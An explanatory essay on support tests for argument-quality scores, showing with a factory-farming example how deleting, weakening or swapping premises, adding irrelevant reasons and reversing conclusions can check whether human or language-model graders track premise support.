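# Testing whether argument quality scores track support: deleting premises, adding irrelevant reasons and reversing conclusions

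## What a support test asks of an argument score

In logic, an argument is a group of statements in which someone offers some, the premises, as reasons to accept another, the conclusion. A moral argument has a conclusion about what is right or wrong, or what people ought to do. People often grade arguments, as when teachers mark essays, debate judges pick winners or survey participants rate advice. Large language models (LLMs, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT) now grade some arguments too. The grader is the person or model that scores an argument, and the quality score is the resulting rating, ranking or rubric total.

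An argument can get a high quality score because its premises support its conclusion, because the text is long or fluent, or because the grader already favored the conclusion. The score alone doesn't show which. A support test is an experiment for distinguishing these explanations. The tester edits the argument so that its premises support the conclusion either less than before or exactly as much, then checks whether the score drops when support is reduced and stays the same when it isn't.

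### Acceptability, relevance and sufficiency

Formal logic strictly requires a good argument to have true premises and a conclusion that follows from them necessarily. Most everyday arguments fail this standard, and people often can't agree on what would establish the truth of a moral premise. Informal logic, the study of reasoning in ordinary language, uses a looser standard. The philosophers Ralph Johnson and J. Anthony Blair, and Trudy Govier in her own textbook, require premises to be acceptable (reasonable to believe), relevant (each one bears on the conclusion) and sufficient (together they give enough reason to accept the conclusion). An argument that meets all three criteria is called cogent.

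*Computational Argumentation Quality Assessment in Natural Language* (Wachsmuth, Naderi and colleagues, 2017) turned these criteria into ratings. A premise has "local relevance" if it contributes to the acceptance or rejection of the conclusion. An argument has "local sufficiency" if its premises together make it rational to draw the conclusion. ("Local" ratings concern a single argument, while "global" ones concern its part in a whole discussion.) Cogency is one of three broad qualities in the scheme. The others are effectiveness, which is success in persuading an audience through such things as clarity, credibility and emotional appeal, and reasonableness, which is how well the argumentation helps to resolve the issue. These three qualities, their sub-criteria and an overall score make up fifteen dimensions. Three annotators used them to rate 320 short texts from online debate portals,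 on topics such as banning plastic water bottles, from 1 (low) to 3 (high). *ArgBench* (Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues, 2026) still includes those ratings among its tasks for testing language models.

Support is the degree to which the premises, if accepted, give reason to accept the conclusion. It covers relevance and sufficiency but not acceptability, because someone who thinks a premise is false can still see what would follow from it.

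In practice, the ratings tend to rise and fall together. In the 2017 data, cogency and effectiveness correlated at 0.81. Overall quality correlated with cogency at 0.84, with effectiveness at 0.81 and with reasonableness at 0.86. Well-supported arguments may be more persuasive, or each annotator may have formed one impression of a text and let it influence every rating. Wachsmuth and colleagues left the analysis of cause and effect to later work, and the correlations alone can't show which explanation is right. Testing this requires changing an argument's support while leaving the rest of the text as it was.

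### The farming argument, and five ways to edit it

Here is a short moral argument against buying factory-farmed meat. It is an illustration, and nothing below depends on whether it is right.

- P1. Factory farming causes animals intense, prolonged suffering.
- P2. It is wrong to pay for practices that cause intense suffering when one's gain is minor.
- P3. Most buyers' gain from factory-farmed meat over the alternatives is minor.
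- P4. Factory farming breeds resistant bacteria that harm people.
- C. Therefore, most buyers ought not to buy factory-farmed meat.

P1, P2 and P3 are linked premises, which support C only in combination. P4 is a separate, convergent reason that gives C some support by itself.

| Edit | What the grader now reads | Support for the stated conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Delete P1 | P2, P3 and P4, therefore C | Falls |
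| Weaken P1 | "Factory farming causes animals some discomfort", with the rest unchanged | Falls |
| Swap P1 for an unrelated fact | "Supermarkets usually keep meat in refrigerated cabinets", with the rest unchanged | Falls |
| Add an irrelevant reason | P1 to P4 plus "Many supermarkets have redesigned their meat counters", therefore C | Stays the same |
| Reverse C | P1 to P4, therefore "Most buyers do nothing wrong in buying factory-farmed meat" | Collapses |

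Deleting P1 leaves P2's claim that paying for intense suffering is wrong, but no premise then connects factory farming to intense suffering. P4 still gives C some support. Weakening P1 to "some discomfort" hurts the argument about as much, because P2 is only about intense suffering. Replacing P1 with an unrelated fact keeps the text at roughly its original length, which makes it harder to attribute a lower score to brevity. Adding an irrelevant reason makes the text longer, and might make it look better informed, without adding any support for C. Reversing the conclusion keeps every premise, but the premises now count against the conclusion.

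Weakening a premise makes it easier to accept but reduces its support for the conclusion. Even a defender of industrial farming might grant the new P1, that the animals suffer some discomfort. A grader could reasonably give the argument a higher overall score after that edit, so the tester would learn little unless the grader had been asked specifically about support.

The correct response to a reversed conclusion can depend just as much on how the question is worded. Under the 2017 definition, a relevant premise is one that contributes to accepting *or rejecting* the conclusion, so P1 to P3 are as relevant to the reversed C as they were to the original. Only the sufficiency score should fall sharply. Mirzakhmedova, Gohsen and colleagues (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Reliable Argument Quality Annotators?*, used simplified definitions for novice raters, in which relevant reasons "tell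 why one could accept the conclusion". Under that wording, the relevance score should drop too, even though the argument and the edit are the same.

### Checking the direction of change

Thoughtful people disagree about whether most buyers ought to avoid factory-farmed meat, as they do about most moral conclusions worth arguing over. It is hardly easier to say whether the argument deserves a 6 out of 10 or an 8. So a tester has no answer key to check the scores against, unlike someone testing a grader of arithmetic homework.

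The edited pair does come with an answer key, but it gives only the expected direction of any change in score. Someone who accepts C and someone who rejects it can agree that the argument makes a weaker case without P1, even if they disagree about how much weaker. If s(A) is the score of the original and s(A′) the score of the edited version, the test predicts that s(A′) − s(A) will be negative when P1 is deleted and about zero when the irrelevant reason is added.

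Comparing the difference between scores also removes the effect of a grader's own opinion, if that opinion shifts the scores for both versions by the same amount. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a vegetarian gives the original argument 9 and a cattle farmer gives it 5, perhaps partly because of their own opinions. If deleting P1 lowers the vegetarian's score to 6 and the farmer's to 2, both scores fall by 3 and both graders pass. If the vegetarian still gives 9 without P1, something other than support is keeping the score high.

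A support test works only if the edit changes nothing except how well the premises support the conclusion, which is rare. Deleting a premise also shortens the text, so a grader that rewards length would lower the score and pass the test without tracking support. To check for this, the tester can compare the drop in score with the change after a control edit, which is similar in size and style but leaves support unchanged.

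The right direction for a score to move is not always obvious. A grader who knows a lot about farming may supply the missing P1 from memory, without noticing, and still find the conclusion well supported. That grader's confidence in C may be reasonable, but it is wrong as a score for the text. A grader could also handle all five edits correctly while having poor judgement about whether anyone should accept P2 as a principle, because the test does not measure whether premises are acceptable.

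### Why high ratings and agreement don't settle it

A more direct approach would be to ask people whether the reasoning is good. Several studies have done something like this with moral advice and moral explanations. Terwiesch and Meincke (2023), in *Can AI Provide Ethical Advice?*, took dilemmas from "The Ethicist", a New York Times column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, and compared his advice with advice from OpenAI's language model GPT-4. People recruited online, MBA students and a panel of ethics experts judged how useful the advice was. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's own publication, the raters did not know the source, all three groups rated the advice highly, and the groups that saw both kinds could not tell them apart.

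That is a respectable result for GPT-4 as an adviser. But advice can be useful because it is practical or tactful, or because it says clearly what the reader already half knew. Comparing two complete answers can't separate those virtues from the quality of the reasons.

In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) asked a representative sample of 299 U.S. adults to rate moral evaluations written by people and by GPT-4, again without naming the source. According to The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine, people tended to find the AI's answers more virtuous, intelligent, trustworthy and rational. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes the advantage to style and points out that the human answers came from university undergraduates. The ten pairs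 of texts may differ in both style and reasoning, so the ratings alone don't show which difference people were responding to.

Beliefs about the author may come into it as well. In *A moral Turing test*, people agreed more with justifications that they believed to be human, whatever the actual source. Authorship has no bearing on whether premises support a conclusion. (The influence could also run backwards, with people guessing that anything they agreed with must have come from a person.)

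It may be safer to use many graders and trust them where they agree. Stab and Gurevych (2017), in *Recognizing Insufficiently Supported Arguments in Argumentative Essays*, found that human annotators agreed substantially on whether premises were sufficient, which suggests that people can apply the criterion to real texts. Agreement was weaker on the debate-portal arguments of Wachsmuth and colleagues, where the two annotators who agreed most on local sufficiency reached 0.44 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

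Language models score far higher on this measure. On the same arguments, Mirzakhmedova and colleagues got overall alphas of 0.98 and 0.99 from PaLM 2, a Google model, compared with roughly 0.4 from people. But the human figure compares different people, while the model figure compares repeated runs of one model on one prompt, so a grader that always rewarded length would also get a high alpha. PaLM 2 was also less consistent when the prompt asked for an explanation along with the rating, with alpha falling to between 0.76 and 0.78.

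More recent models also agree with themselves more than they agree with human graders. Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin (2026), in *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models*, had twelve models choose the better of two arguments on the same topic. Fewer than 7.75% of the choices changed over three runs, yet the best model's agreement with human choices was only moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.493, which also corrects for chance. Some of the disagreement may come from the human judgments, since only one crowdworker judged each pair and we don't know how often two people would have agreed.

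Even if a grader's scores matched people's perfectly, that would not show that the scores track support. *Discerning What Matters* (2025) compares this to a system that perfectly predicts how people answer maths questions. The system would reproduce common errors, such as the belief that multiplication always makes numbers bigger, and its predictions would not show mathematical competence. Similarly, if people give higher scores to moral arguments with fluent padding, a grader that has learned to predict those scores will do the same.

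The clearest case in which agreement between judges did not track evidence comes from debating, on topics that were not chosen for being moral. In the 2025 debate task at Touché, a competition for argumentation software, programs used retrieved arguments to reply to a simulated user. Other programs judged the replies by four conversational maxims that the organisers took from the philosopher Paul Grice: quantity, quality, relation and manner. Quality is the closest to support, since it requires a reply to be correct and backed by evidence. Miyaguchi and Johnston (2026), in *DS@GT ARC at Touché*, analysed the scores of six LLM judges, which were 2024 or 2025 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The judges' scores correlated at roughly 0.65 to 0.91 on quantity, quality and relation, and scores from models made by the same company tended to be especially close.

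On quality, that consensus matched the official annotations poorly. The judges averaged 0.244 on F1, which combines wrongly approved and wrongly rejected replies into one score with a maximum of 1. The organisers' baseline judge scored 0.38, and its figures match those from approving every reply. In one exchange, a user argued that the Earth is round, and the program agreed when it should have opposed the user. The official annotators failed that reply on all four maxims, while all six LLM judges passed it on all four.

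The official annotations are also open to question. The organisers' simple baseline debater scored a perfect 1.00 on quality, while the LLM debaters scored between 0.02 and 0.31, which may reflect a narrow reading of "quality" more than the merits of the replies. Miyaguchi and Johnston complain that the maxim lumps together factual accuracy, evidence, valid reasoning and usefulness in the debate. So there are two camps of graders and no obvious way to show which is right. Editing the replies would at least give them common ground, because both camps ought to lower the score of a well-evidenced reply when its evidence is removed.

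### A stable verdict is a different thing

Much of the research on AI and moral judgement tests the consistency of a model's own verdicts on moral questions. These are not support tests, though they are easily mistaken for them. *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* starts from the premise that a reliable adviser must give the same advice on the same issue. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* reports that ChatGPT's advice on two famous dilemmas became more utilitarian between two versions, meaning more inclined to judge by the total of good and harm than by individual rights. Maximilian Maier and his colleagues, in work described in PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, compared language models with people on moral dilemmas, partly to find out whether the wording of a question changes the answer.

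Support tracking concerns how a model scores somebody else's argument, which is separate from whether the model's own verdicts are stable. A model might condemn factory farming however the user phrases the question, yet give the farming argument 9 out of 10 both with P1 and without it. Its scores would not be tracking support. Another model might change its mind about C from day to day but always score the complete argument above the damaged one. That model would be an unreliable moral adviser, but it would have graded this comparison correctly.

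The two kinds of test usually call for opposite results. In a test of verdict stability, the experimenter changes something that shouldn't matter, such as the phrasing, and the answer should stay the same. When a support test removes P1, the grader fails if its score stays the same. Verdict stability does bear on a support test when the tester reverses the conclusion. If a grader's opinion of C influences its scores, it will tend to favour whichever version has the conclusion it agrees with, and the more stable the opinion, the more consistent the bias.

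## Predicting how the score should change

Before editing an argument, the tester has to work out what each premise does in it, because deleting some premises doesn't reduce the support for the conclusion. An argument map, a diagram with lines running from the premises to the conclusion, helps with this. Linked premises share a line, as P1, P2 and P3 do in a map of the farming argument, while a convergent premise such as P4 has its own. Some arguments are partly serial: one premise supports another, which supports the conclusion. If the farming argument cited a survey of injured hens as evidence for P1, deleting the survey would weaken the case for C only by weakening P1.

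The philosopher James Freeman distinguishes linked from convergent premises by imagining a critic who interrupts after each premise. As Yu and Zenker (2022) explain in *Identifying Linked and Convergent Argument Structures*, two premises are linked if the arguer offers one to show why the other is relevant, and convergent if the second answers a request for an additional reason. A critic who hears that factory farming causes animals intense suffering might ask what that has to do with shoppers, and the arguer can answer with P2 and P3. If the critic asks for another reason instead, the arguer can offer P4.

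People who disagree about a policy can still agree on parts of such a map. *Bad Arguments and Objectively Bad Arguments* (Hoffmann and Catrambone, 2023) uses the example of economist Nicholas Stern's 2006 argument that the benefits of strong, early action on climate change far outweigh the costs of not acting. That conclusion is a comparison, so the premises have to cover both doing nothing and acting early. The argument is incomplete without either, and Hoffmann and Catrambone think anyone who understands the conclusion can see this, whatever their values.

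Hoffmann and Catrambone leave some questions about Stern's argument to debate. Critics objected to his discount rate of 1.4%, which determines how much future costs and benefits count today, and some objected to judging climate policy by costs and benefits at all. Even for the "objective" criteria, the two coders had substantial training before they reached good to very good agreement. It would be sensible to have at least two people map an argument independently before anyone edits it.

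### Suspending one premise at a time

Long before anyone tested language models this way, informal logicians removed premises and checked how well the remaining ones supported the conclusion, to distinguish linked premises from convergent ones. The philosopher Douglas Walton, who wrote a 1996 book on argument structure, listed five tests for telling them apart.

Four of the tests differ in only two respects. The first is whether the analyst supposes that a premise is false or suspends it, treating it as neither known to be true nor known to be false. The second is whether the premises count as linked when the conclusion then loses all its support or when too little remains. Irving Copi and Carl Cohen suppose the premise false and require a total loss of support. Freeman also requires a total loss, but only suspends the premise.

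Deleting a premise is closest to suspending it. A reader who never sees P1 hasn't learned that farm animals live in comfort. If the text denied P1, the reader would have a reason to think that the principle in P2 doesn't apply, so the score might drop more.

Without P4, suspending P1 leaves only P2 and P3, which give no reason to accept C on their own, so P1 is linked to them. With P4 included, suspending P1 no longer removes all support for C, so Freeman's test, applied to the whole argument, would classify P1 as convergent. Walton thought that the same test would work for any number of premises. Yu and Zenker doubt it, and this example supports their doubt, because the analyst has to guess which premises form a group before using the test to confirm the guess.

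Walton's fifth test, which has several versions, compares degrees of support. Stephen Thomas counted premises as linked if removing one weakens the support for the conclusion. Yu and Zenker object with an example from the literature, in which someone concludes that a man has been swimming because his swimming suit is wet and his hair is plastered down. Each clue seems to be a separate reason, but removing either weakens the case, so Thomas's test counts them as linked. It would also link P4 to the other farming premises. Malcolm Acock instead asked whether the premises together give more support than the sum of what each gives alone. Robert Yanal revised Thomas's version to require a *much* greater difference, but didn't specify how much is enough.

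Walton considered Yanal's test the best of those available. According to the commentary *R. Yanal's "Linked and Convergent Reasons – Again"*, Yanal conceded in 2003 that the test violated many conditions people had presumed to hold for the distinction.

### What the dispute means for a tester

Yu and Zenker's main objection applies to all five tests. Analysts are supposed to map an argument before judging its strength, but every test requires them to judge how strong the argument would be without a premise. For instance, an analyst who says that plastered hair is sufficient evidence of swimming must already have decided that a shower is an unlikely explanation.

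They also find an inconsistency in the swimming argument, where the wet swimming suit is supposed to be a sufficient reason by itself. If the argument also states the rule that a wet swimming suit implies that its owner has been swimming, the suit and the rule look linked, which means that the suit was not sufficient by itself. An analyst could avoid the contradiction by letting readers supply the rule silently, but then the suit is sufficient in both versions and the linked argument becomes convergent.

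P2 has the same role in the farming argument as the rule about wet suits. Many readers already believe something like P2, so they might find C well supported by P1 and P3 alone. A prediction about deleting P2 is therefore less certain than one about deleting P1, even though the map links both to C in the same way.

Informal logicians have not settled the matter. Freeman (2024) replied to Yu and Zenker on whether his own distinction needs only relevance or also dependence between premises. Yu (2025), in *The Argument Scheme-based Approach to Argument Structure*, accepts that the swimming argument can reasonably count as either linked or convergent. *The Linked Convergent Distinction* (2014) proposes that the distinction applies primarily to types of support, and only derivatively to premises and arguments.

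Much of this doesn't prevent a tester from running a support test. The circularity is a problem for anyone who wants a theory of structure independent of strength, but a support test is about strength anyway. The tester needs to know whether C would have less support without P1, and can judge that directly. Someone other than the grader must make the judgement, before anyone has seen the scores. Otherwise the tester could explain away any failure by redrawing the argument map.

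The distinction between linked and convergent arguments also remains useful in practice. *The TRUE Test of Linkage* (Vorobej, 1994) bases its own test on the intuition that linked arguments are especially vulnerable to local criticism. ICAR's *Linked Argumentation* summarises Walton's related point that a critic can defeat a linked argument by showing that one premise is false, but has to deal with convergent reasons separately. A defender of C could concede P4 and still argue from the other premises, but conceding that animals don't suffer on factory farms would mean losing the support of P2 and P3 as well.

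### Putting numbers on support

A map shows the direction of a change but not its size. Hahn and Oaksford (2007) offer a theory of the size, based on probability, in *The rationality of informal argumentation*. They examine traditional fallacies, such as begging the question and arguing from ignorance, and argue that arguments of the same form can be strong or weak depending on their content. In an earlier article, they argue that a theory of how convincing an argument *ought* to be is possible and should be Bayesian. A Bayesian treats belief as a matter of degree and uses probability theory to work out how new information should change it.

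The simplest way to do the calculation is with odds:

odds of C after the argument = odds of C before it × likelihood ratio of the premises

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the premises if C is true, divided by their probability if C is false. The premises support C if the ratio is above 1, count against it if the ratio is below 1, and make no difference if it is exactly 1. Odds of *x* to 1 are equivalent to a probability of *x*/(*x* + 1).

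Suppose a reader starts with odds of 1:1, which is a probability of 0.50. Let P1 to P3 together have a likelihood ratio of 4, and let P4 have a ratio of 1.5. (These numbers are invented.) The full argument brings the odds to 4 × 1.5 = 6 to 1, a probability of 0.86. Deleting P4 lowers the odds to 4 to 1, a probability of 0.80. If any one of P1 to P3 is deleted, only P4 counts, so the odds are 1.5 to 1, a probability of 0.60. If all four are deleted, the probability stays at 0.50.

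Multiplying 4 by 1.5 assumes that the two lines of support are independent, so that learning P4 would not change how strongly P1 to P3 support C. That is doubtful here, because P3 probably strengthens P4's support for C as well. If buyers gained a great deal from factory-farmed meat, some harm from resistant bacteria might not make it wrong to buy. The figure without P3 should therefore perhaps be a little below 0.60.

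The calculation also assumes that the reader accepts the premises, adds nothing from memory, and gets no support from two linked premises without the third. The last assumption is the least plausible because of the problem with P2. A ratio as low as 4 only makes sense if P2 is a rule with exceptions. If P2 held without exception, P1 to P3 would come close to proving C, so the ratio would be very large and P4 would add almost nothing.

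A moral conclusion may not have a probability if moral claims are neither true nor false. Someone who thinks they are neither could still use the numbers to represent how confidently a person accepts C, but would need another reason to think this confidence should follow the rules of probability.

The starting odds matter too. Here is the same calculation for a sceptic, an undecided reader and a sympathiser.

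| Premises in the text | Sceptic, starting at 0.20 | Undecided, starting at 0.50 | Sympathiser, starting at 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 to P4 | 0.60 | 0.86 | 0.96 |
| Without P4 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| Without any one of P1 to P3 | 0.27 | 0.60 | 0.86 |
| None | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.80 |

All three readers should rank the four versions in the same order, but their scores should drop by different amounts. Deleting P1 lowers the score by 0.33 for the sceptic, 0.26 for the undecided reader and only 0.10 for the sympathiser, who was nearly convinced already. The vegetarian and the cattle farmer had equal drops only because that example assumed that a grader's opinion shifts both of their scores equally. That assumption holds for log odds (the logarithm of the odds), where deleting P1 subtracts log 4 for every reader, but not for probabilities.

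A grader who reports these probabilities as quality scores is reporting confidence in C rather than how well the argument supports it. The sympathiser gives C a probability of 0.80 even with no premises, so none of that confidence comes from the argument. The likelihood ratio measures support, and for the full argument it is 6 whoever reads it.

Acock's test for linked premises has the same problem with scales. For the undecided reader, P4 alone adds 0.10 and the linked group alone adds 0.30. Together they add 0.36, which is less than the sum of 0.40, so the test classifies P4 as convergent with the group, as the map does. For the sceptic, P4 alone adds 0.07 and the group alone adds 0.30. Together they add 0.40, which is more than the sum of 0.37, so the test classifies P4 as linked to the group, although the argument is the same. On the log-odds scale, the separate effects sum exactly to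 the joint effect for both readers.

### When either premise would do

Deleting premises one at a time works badly when either of two premises would be enough without the other. Suppose someone adds P5 to the farming argument: "Animals on factory farms are in severe distress for most of their lives." This makes nearly the same claim as P1, and either is enough to connect factory farming with the principle in P2. The undecided reader's probability for C should be 0.86 with both premises and stay at 0.86 if only one is deleted, but deleting both lowers it to 0.60. A tester who only deleted one at a time might conclude that the animals' suffering has no bearing on C.

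If either of two premises is enough to support the conclusion without the other, the score need not change when only one is deleted. The tester should identify such premises on the argument map beforehand and delete them together as well as separately.

Shapley values are another way to handle the problem. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised them in the 1950s to divide the proceeds of a joint effort among its participants. Applied to an argument, the method adds the premises one by one, in every possible order, and records how much each contributes when it is added. A premise's Shapley value is the average of its contributions over all the orders.

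If P2, P3 and P4 stay in the text, P1 and P5 can be added in two orders. In either order, the first one added raises the probability from 0.60 to 0.86 and the second adds nothing. Each premise adds 0.26 in one order and zero in the other, so each has a Shapley value of 0.13, half the total increase. That seems fairer than giving both zero.

A premise's Shapley value is still a poor guide to the effect of deleting it. The original argument, without P5, has four premises, which can be added in 24 orders. In 18 of them, P4 is added before the linked group is complete and raises the probability by 0.10. In the other six it is added last and raises the probability by 0.06. Its Shapley value is the average, 0.089. P1, P2 and P3 share the rest of the total equally, which with these numbers also happens to be 0.089 each. All four premises have the same Shapley value, yet deleting P1 lowers the probability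 by 0.26 and deleting P4 lowers it by 0.06.

Shapley values divide the credit for the whole argument among its premises. A support test instead needs a prediction for one edited text, which the tester gets by working out the support in that text. Computing Shapley values from a grader's actual scores would also require scoring every combination of premises, which means 16 versions of the farming argument and 1,024 versions of an argument with ten premises.

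### Does a moral reason always weigh the same?

Moral philosophers have a more basic worry about varying one thing at a time, though they often do it themselves. In an example by James Rachels, a man wants his young cousin dead so he can inherit the family house. In one version he finds the boy unconscious in the bath and turns on the tap to drown him. In the other the water is already running, and he watches the boy drown. The man seems equally bad in both versions, and Rachels concluded that the difference between killing and letting die doesn't matter in itself.

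Shelly Kagan's article *The additive fallacy* (1988) named the mistake in this style of argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Reasoning* explains that a factor that makes a certain difference between one pair of cases need not make the same difference, or any, between another pair. Killing might be no worse than letting die when a greedy cousin does either, but much worse in other cases. Kagan concluded that moral theorists need some account of how factors interact.

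Jonathan Dancy goes further and defends holism of reasons, the view that a consideration that is a reason in one case may be no reason in another, or may count the other way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* illustrates this with an object that looks red to someone. Normally that is a reason to believe the object is red, but if the person has taken a drug that makes blue things look red, it is a reason to believe the object is blue. Similarly, the fact that something is illegal is usually a reason against doing it, but it may be a reason for doing it as a protest against an intrusive law.

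Holists have names for features of a situation that affect a reason without being reasons themselves. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016), the fact that a remark is funny is a reason to make it. A receptive audience "enables" that reason, offensiveness may "defeat" it, and a gloomy mood that needs breaking may "intensify" it. P3 could be an enabler. A buyer's small gain from meat is hardly a reason to avoid it, but it removes an excuse and so lets the animals' suffering count in full.

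Deleting P1 while keeping everything else the same looks a lot like what Rachels did. But Kagan objects to applying the result to other cases, and a support test doesn't have to do that. It compares how well two versions of one argument support C. P1 might matter less in another argument, but that isn't an objection to this comparison.

How much the score should fall when a premise is deleted depends on the rest of the argument. Suppose an argument against some medical experiments begins with the premise that they cause animals intense suffering, and the experiments are likely to save many lives. P2 applies only to paying for suffering when the gain is minor, so here it does not combine with the suffering premise to support the conclusion. A tester who had measured a drop of 0.26 for deleting P1 from the farming argument could not expect the same drop from deleting the suffering premise here.

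The trouble is partly arithmetical. *A dilemma for reasons additivity* (Keeling, 2021) examines a model of what people ought to do in which each factor has a fixed weight, which is added when the factor is present and subtracted when it is absent. A person ought to act if the total is high enough. When only one of two factors is present, the total is either *w*₁ − *w*₂ or *w*₂ − *w*₁. Each is the negative of the other, so they can't both be negative or both be positive. If a total of zero is enough, at least one factor will always suffice alone, and the model can't represent a case in which both are needed. If the total has to be above zero, at least one factor will always fail alone, and the model can't represent a case in which either would do.

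Keeling writes about reasons for action, but premises also behave in both of these ways. P1 and P2 are both needed, while either P1 or P5 will do. An argument can easily contain both patterns, and then no single list of premise weights will give the right verdict on every version.

Defenders of additive weights can answer some of the objections by saying that the examples misdescribe the reasons, or that only the most basic reasons add up. They can also combine the enablers and the rest into one larger "whole reason". On that view P1, P2 and P3 are a single reason, and it makes little sense to ask what each of them weighs. Dancy rejects whole reasons, but he and defenders of whole reasons could agree that the farming argument is weaker without P1.

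Predicting whether the score should rise or fall also takes care, because premises can interact. Keeling repeats an example of John Horty's about whether to go for a run. Heat and rain are each reasons not to run, but together they may be a weaker reason than either alone, since rain makes the heat easier to bear. Deleting "it is raining" from an argument against running on a hot day could therefore make the argument stronger. A tester who knows only that rain usually counts against running would wrongly predict a lower score. The map has to show how each premise affects the conclusion given the other premises in the argument.

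The most committed particularists (philosophers who think that moral judgement doesn't depend on principles) would probably dispute the prediction for P2. When someone says "that is stealing, and therefore you should not do it", Dancy's followers can take the speaker to be pointing to a wrong act and naming what makes it wrong, with no principle missing. Read the same way, P1 and P3 could support C without the principle in P2, so deleting it might lower the score only slightly. Someone who thinks that moral reasoning applies principles to cases would expect a substantial drop. A tester who wants both kinds of philosopher to accept the result should delete P1, because P1 contains the reason itself.

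### The expected change for each edit

In the table below, a prediction is firm if anyone who accepts the map and scores only what the text contains should agree with it. Conditional predictions depend on something else, listed in the last column. Most predictions about the overall score are conditional because graders differ in how much weight they give support relative to other qualities.

Two of the edits add material for the argument's own side, either a weak reason or an expert citation. A weak reason should help slightly or make no difference, but it can backfire. Hahn has studied how faint praise can lower people's opinion of someone, and explains this with a version of Bayes' theorem in which the listener may treat the speaker's omissions as significant. A reader who assumes that arguers give their best reasons may take a weak one as a sign that there are no better ones. Citing an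 expert for P1 should make P1 easier to accept if the expert is reliable, but it would not change sufficiency as defined here, which takes the premises as given. Hahn, Harris and Corner argue in *Argument Content and Argument Source* that the Bayesian approach can take account of a source's reliability, which traditional approaches to evaluating arguments don't address.

| Edit | Relevance | Sufficiency | Acceptability | Overall score | What the conditional entries depend on |
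|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete P1 | Falls (conditional) | Falls (firm) | Little change (conditional) | Falls (conditional) | Whether the grader accepted P1, and whether P2 and P3 still count as relevant without it |
| Delete P2 | Same or lower (conditional) | Falls (conditional) | Little change (conditional) | Falls (conditional) | Whether P1 and P3 need a stated principle |
| Delete P4 | No change (firm) | Falls slightly (conditional) | Little change (conditional) | Falls slightly (conditional) | How close P1 to P3 come to proving C, and whether the grader accepted P4 |
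| Delete P1 when P5 makes the same claim | No change (firm) | No change (firm) | No change (firm) | No fall (firm) | None |
| Weaken P1 to "some discomfort" | Same or lower (conditional) | Falls (firm) | No fall (firm) | Either direction (conditional) | How the grader weighs acceptability against support |
| Swap P1 for an unrelated fact | Falls (firm) | Falls (firm) | Either direction (conditional) | Falls (conditional) | Whether the grader finds P1 or the new fact easier to accept |
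| Add an irrelevant reason | Same or lower (conditional) | No change (firm) | Little change (conditional) | No rise (firm) | Whether the ratings cover every premise or only those that matter |
| Add a weak reason for C | Little change (conditional) | Same or slightly higher (conditional) | Little change (conditional) | Either direction (conditional) | Whether the grader takes it as the best reason available |
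| Cite an expert for P1 | No change (firm) | No change (firm) | Rises (conditional) | Rises (conditional) | Whether the expert is reliable |
| Reverse C | Same or lower (conditional) | Falls sharply (firm) | No change (firm) | Falls (firm) | Whether "relevant" includes reasons to reject the conclusion |
| Reword P1 with the same meaning (a control edit) | No change (firm) | No change (firm) | No change (firm) | No change (firm) | None |

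## Deleting, weakening and swapping premises

Once the tester has a prediction, somebody has to produce the edited text. This is harder than crossing out a line in a numbered list, because people write most arguments as paragraphs whose sentences refer back to one another. Here is the farming argument as someone might actually write it:

> People have argued about meat for centuries. Factory farming causes animals intense, prolonged suffering. It is wrong to pay for practices that cause such suffering when one gains little from it, and most buyers gain little from choosing factory-farmed meat over the alternatives. Factory farming also breeds resistant bacteria that harm people. So most buyers ought not to buy factory-farmed meat.

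The opening sentence sets the scene and gives C no support. P1 to P4 follow in order.

### Making the edit

P1 is the best premise to edit, because the prediction for it is the firmest.

Cutting P1 without changing anything else leaves "such suffering" in the next sentence with nothing to refer to. A grader might lower the score because the paragraph is confusing, and the tester would wrongly count that as a pass. Or the grader might infer from "such" that farm animals suffer, in which case the edit hasn't fully removed P1. The "also" in the sentence about bacteria is a weaker clue, since it implies that factory farming does some other harm.

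The tester can fix this by replacing "such suffering" with "intense suffering" and deleting "also". The original needs the same two changes, even though it reads well without them, so that the two versions differ only in P1.

Weakening P1 to "some discomfort" causes the same problem, but it is harder to notice. If P2 still refers to "such suffering", it seems to be about discomfort, so the two premises fit together as well as before and support for C would hardly fall. P2 would just become harder to believe, because few people think it wrong to pay for anything that causes an animal some discomfort. If P2 contains the words "intense suffering" instead, it keeps its meaning, and the weakened P1 no longer connects factory farming to P2.

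Swapping a premise for another sentence avoids shortening the text, but I doubt there is a perfect replacement. "Supermarkets usually keep meat in refrigerated cabinets" has seven words, like P1, but a grader might mark the paragraph down for wandering off the subject of a moral argument. The tester could choose something closer to the topic, such as "Factory farming keeps animals in large, modern buildings", but some readers will take that as a hint that the animals suffer.

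### Making a control edit

Even a clean deletion shortens the text by seven words, so the control edit should delete a sentence of the same length that doesn't support C. The paragraph's opening sentence, which also has seven words, would work.

| Edit to P1 | Control edit |
|---|---|
| Delete "Factory farming causes animals intense, prolonged suffering" | Delete "People have argued about meat for centuries" |
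| Weaken it to "Factory farming causes animals some discomfort" | Reword it as "Factory farming makes animals suffer intensely for long periods" |
| Swap it for "Supermarkets usually keep meat in refrigerated cabinets" | Swap the opening sentence for the same remark about supermarkets |

In the last row, both edited versions contain the odd remark about supermarkets, but only one omits P1. A grader that reacts only to the remark should lower both scores.

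Rewording a premise can remove a claim the argument needs. "Factory-farmed animals suffer intensely for long periods" paraphrases P1 in exactly seven words but omits the claim that factory farming *causes* the suffering, and P2 is about practices that cause suffering. The version in the table is two words longer but keeps the cause.

### Checking the edit before anyone grades it

People who will not see the scores should then read both versions, unlabelled and in random order. They should assume all the premises are true and say which version gives more reason to accept C, or whether they are equal. They should also report any difference in grammar, tone or clarity. If careful readers can't tell that support has fallen, it makes little sense to fault a grader for missing it.

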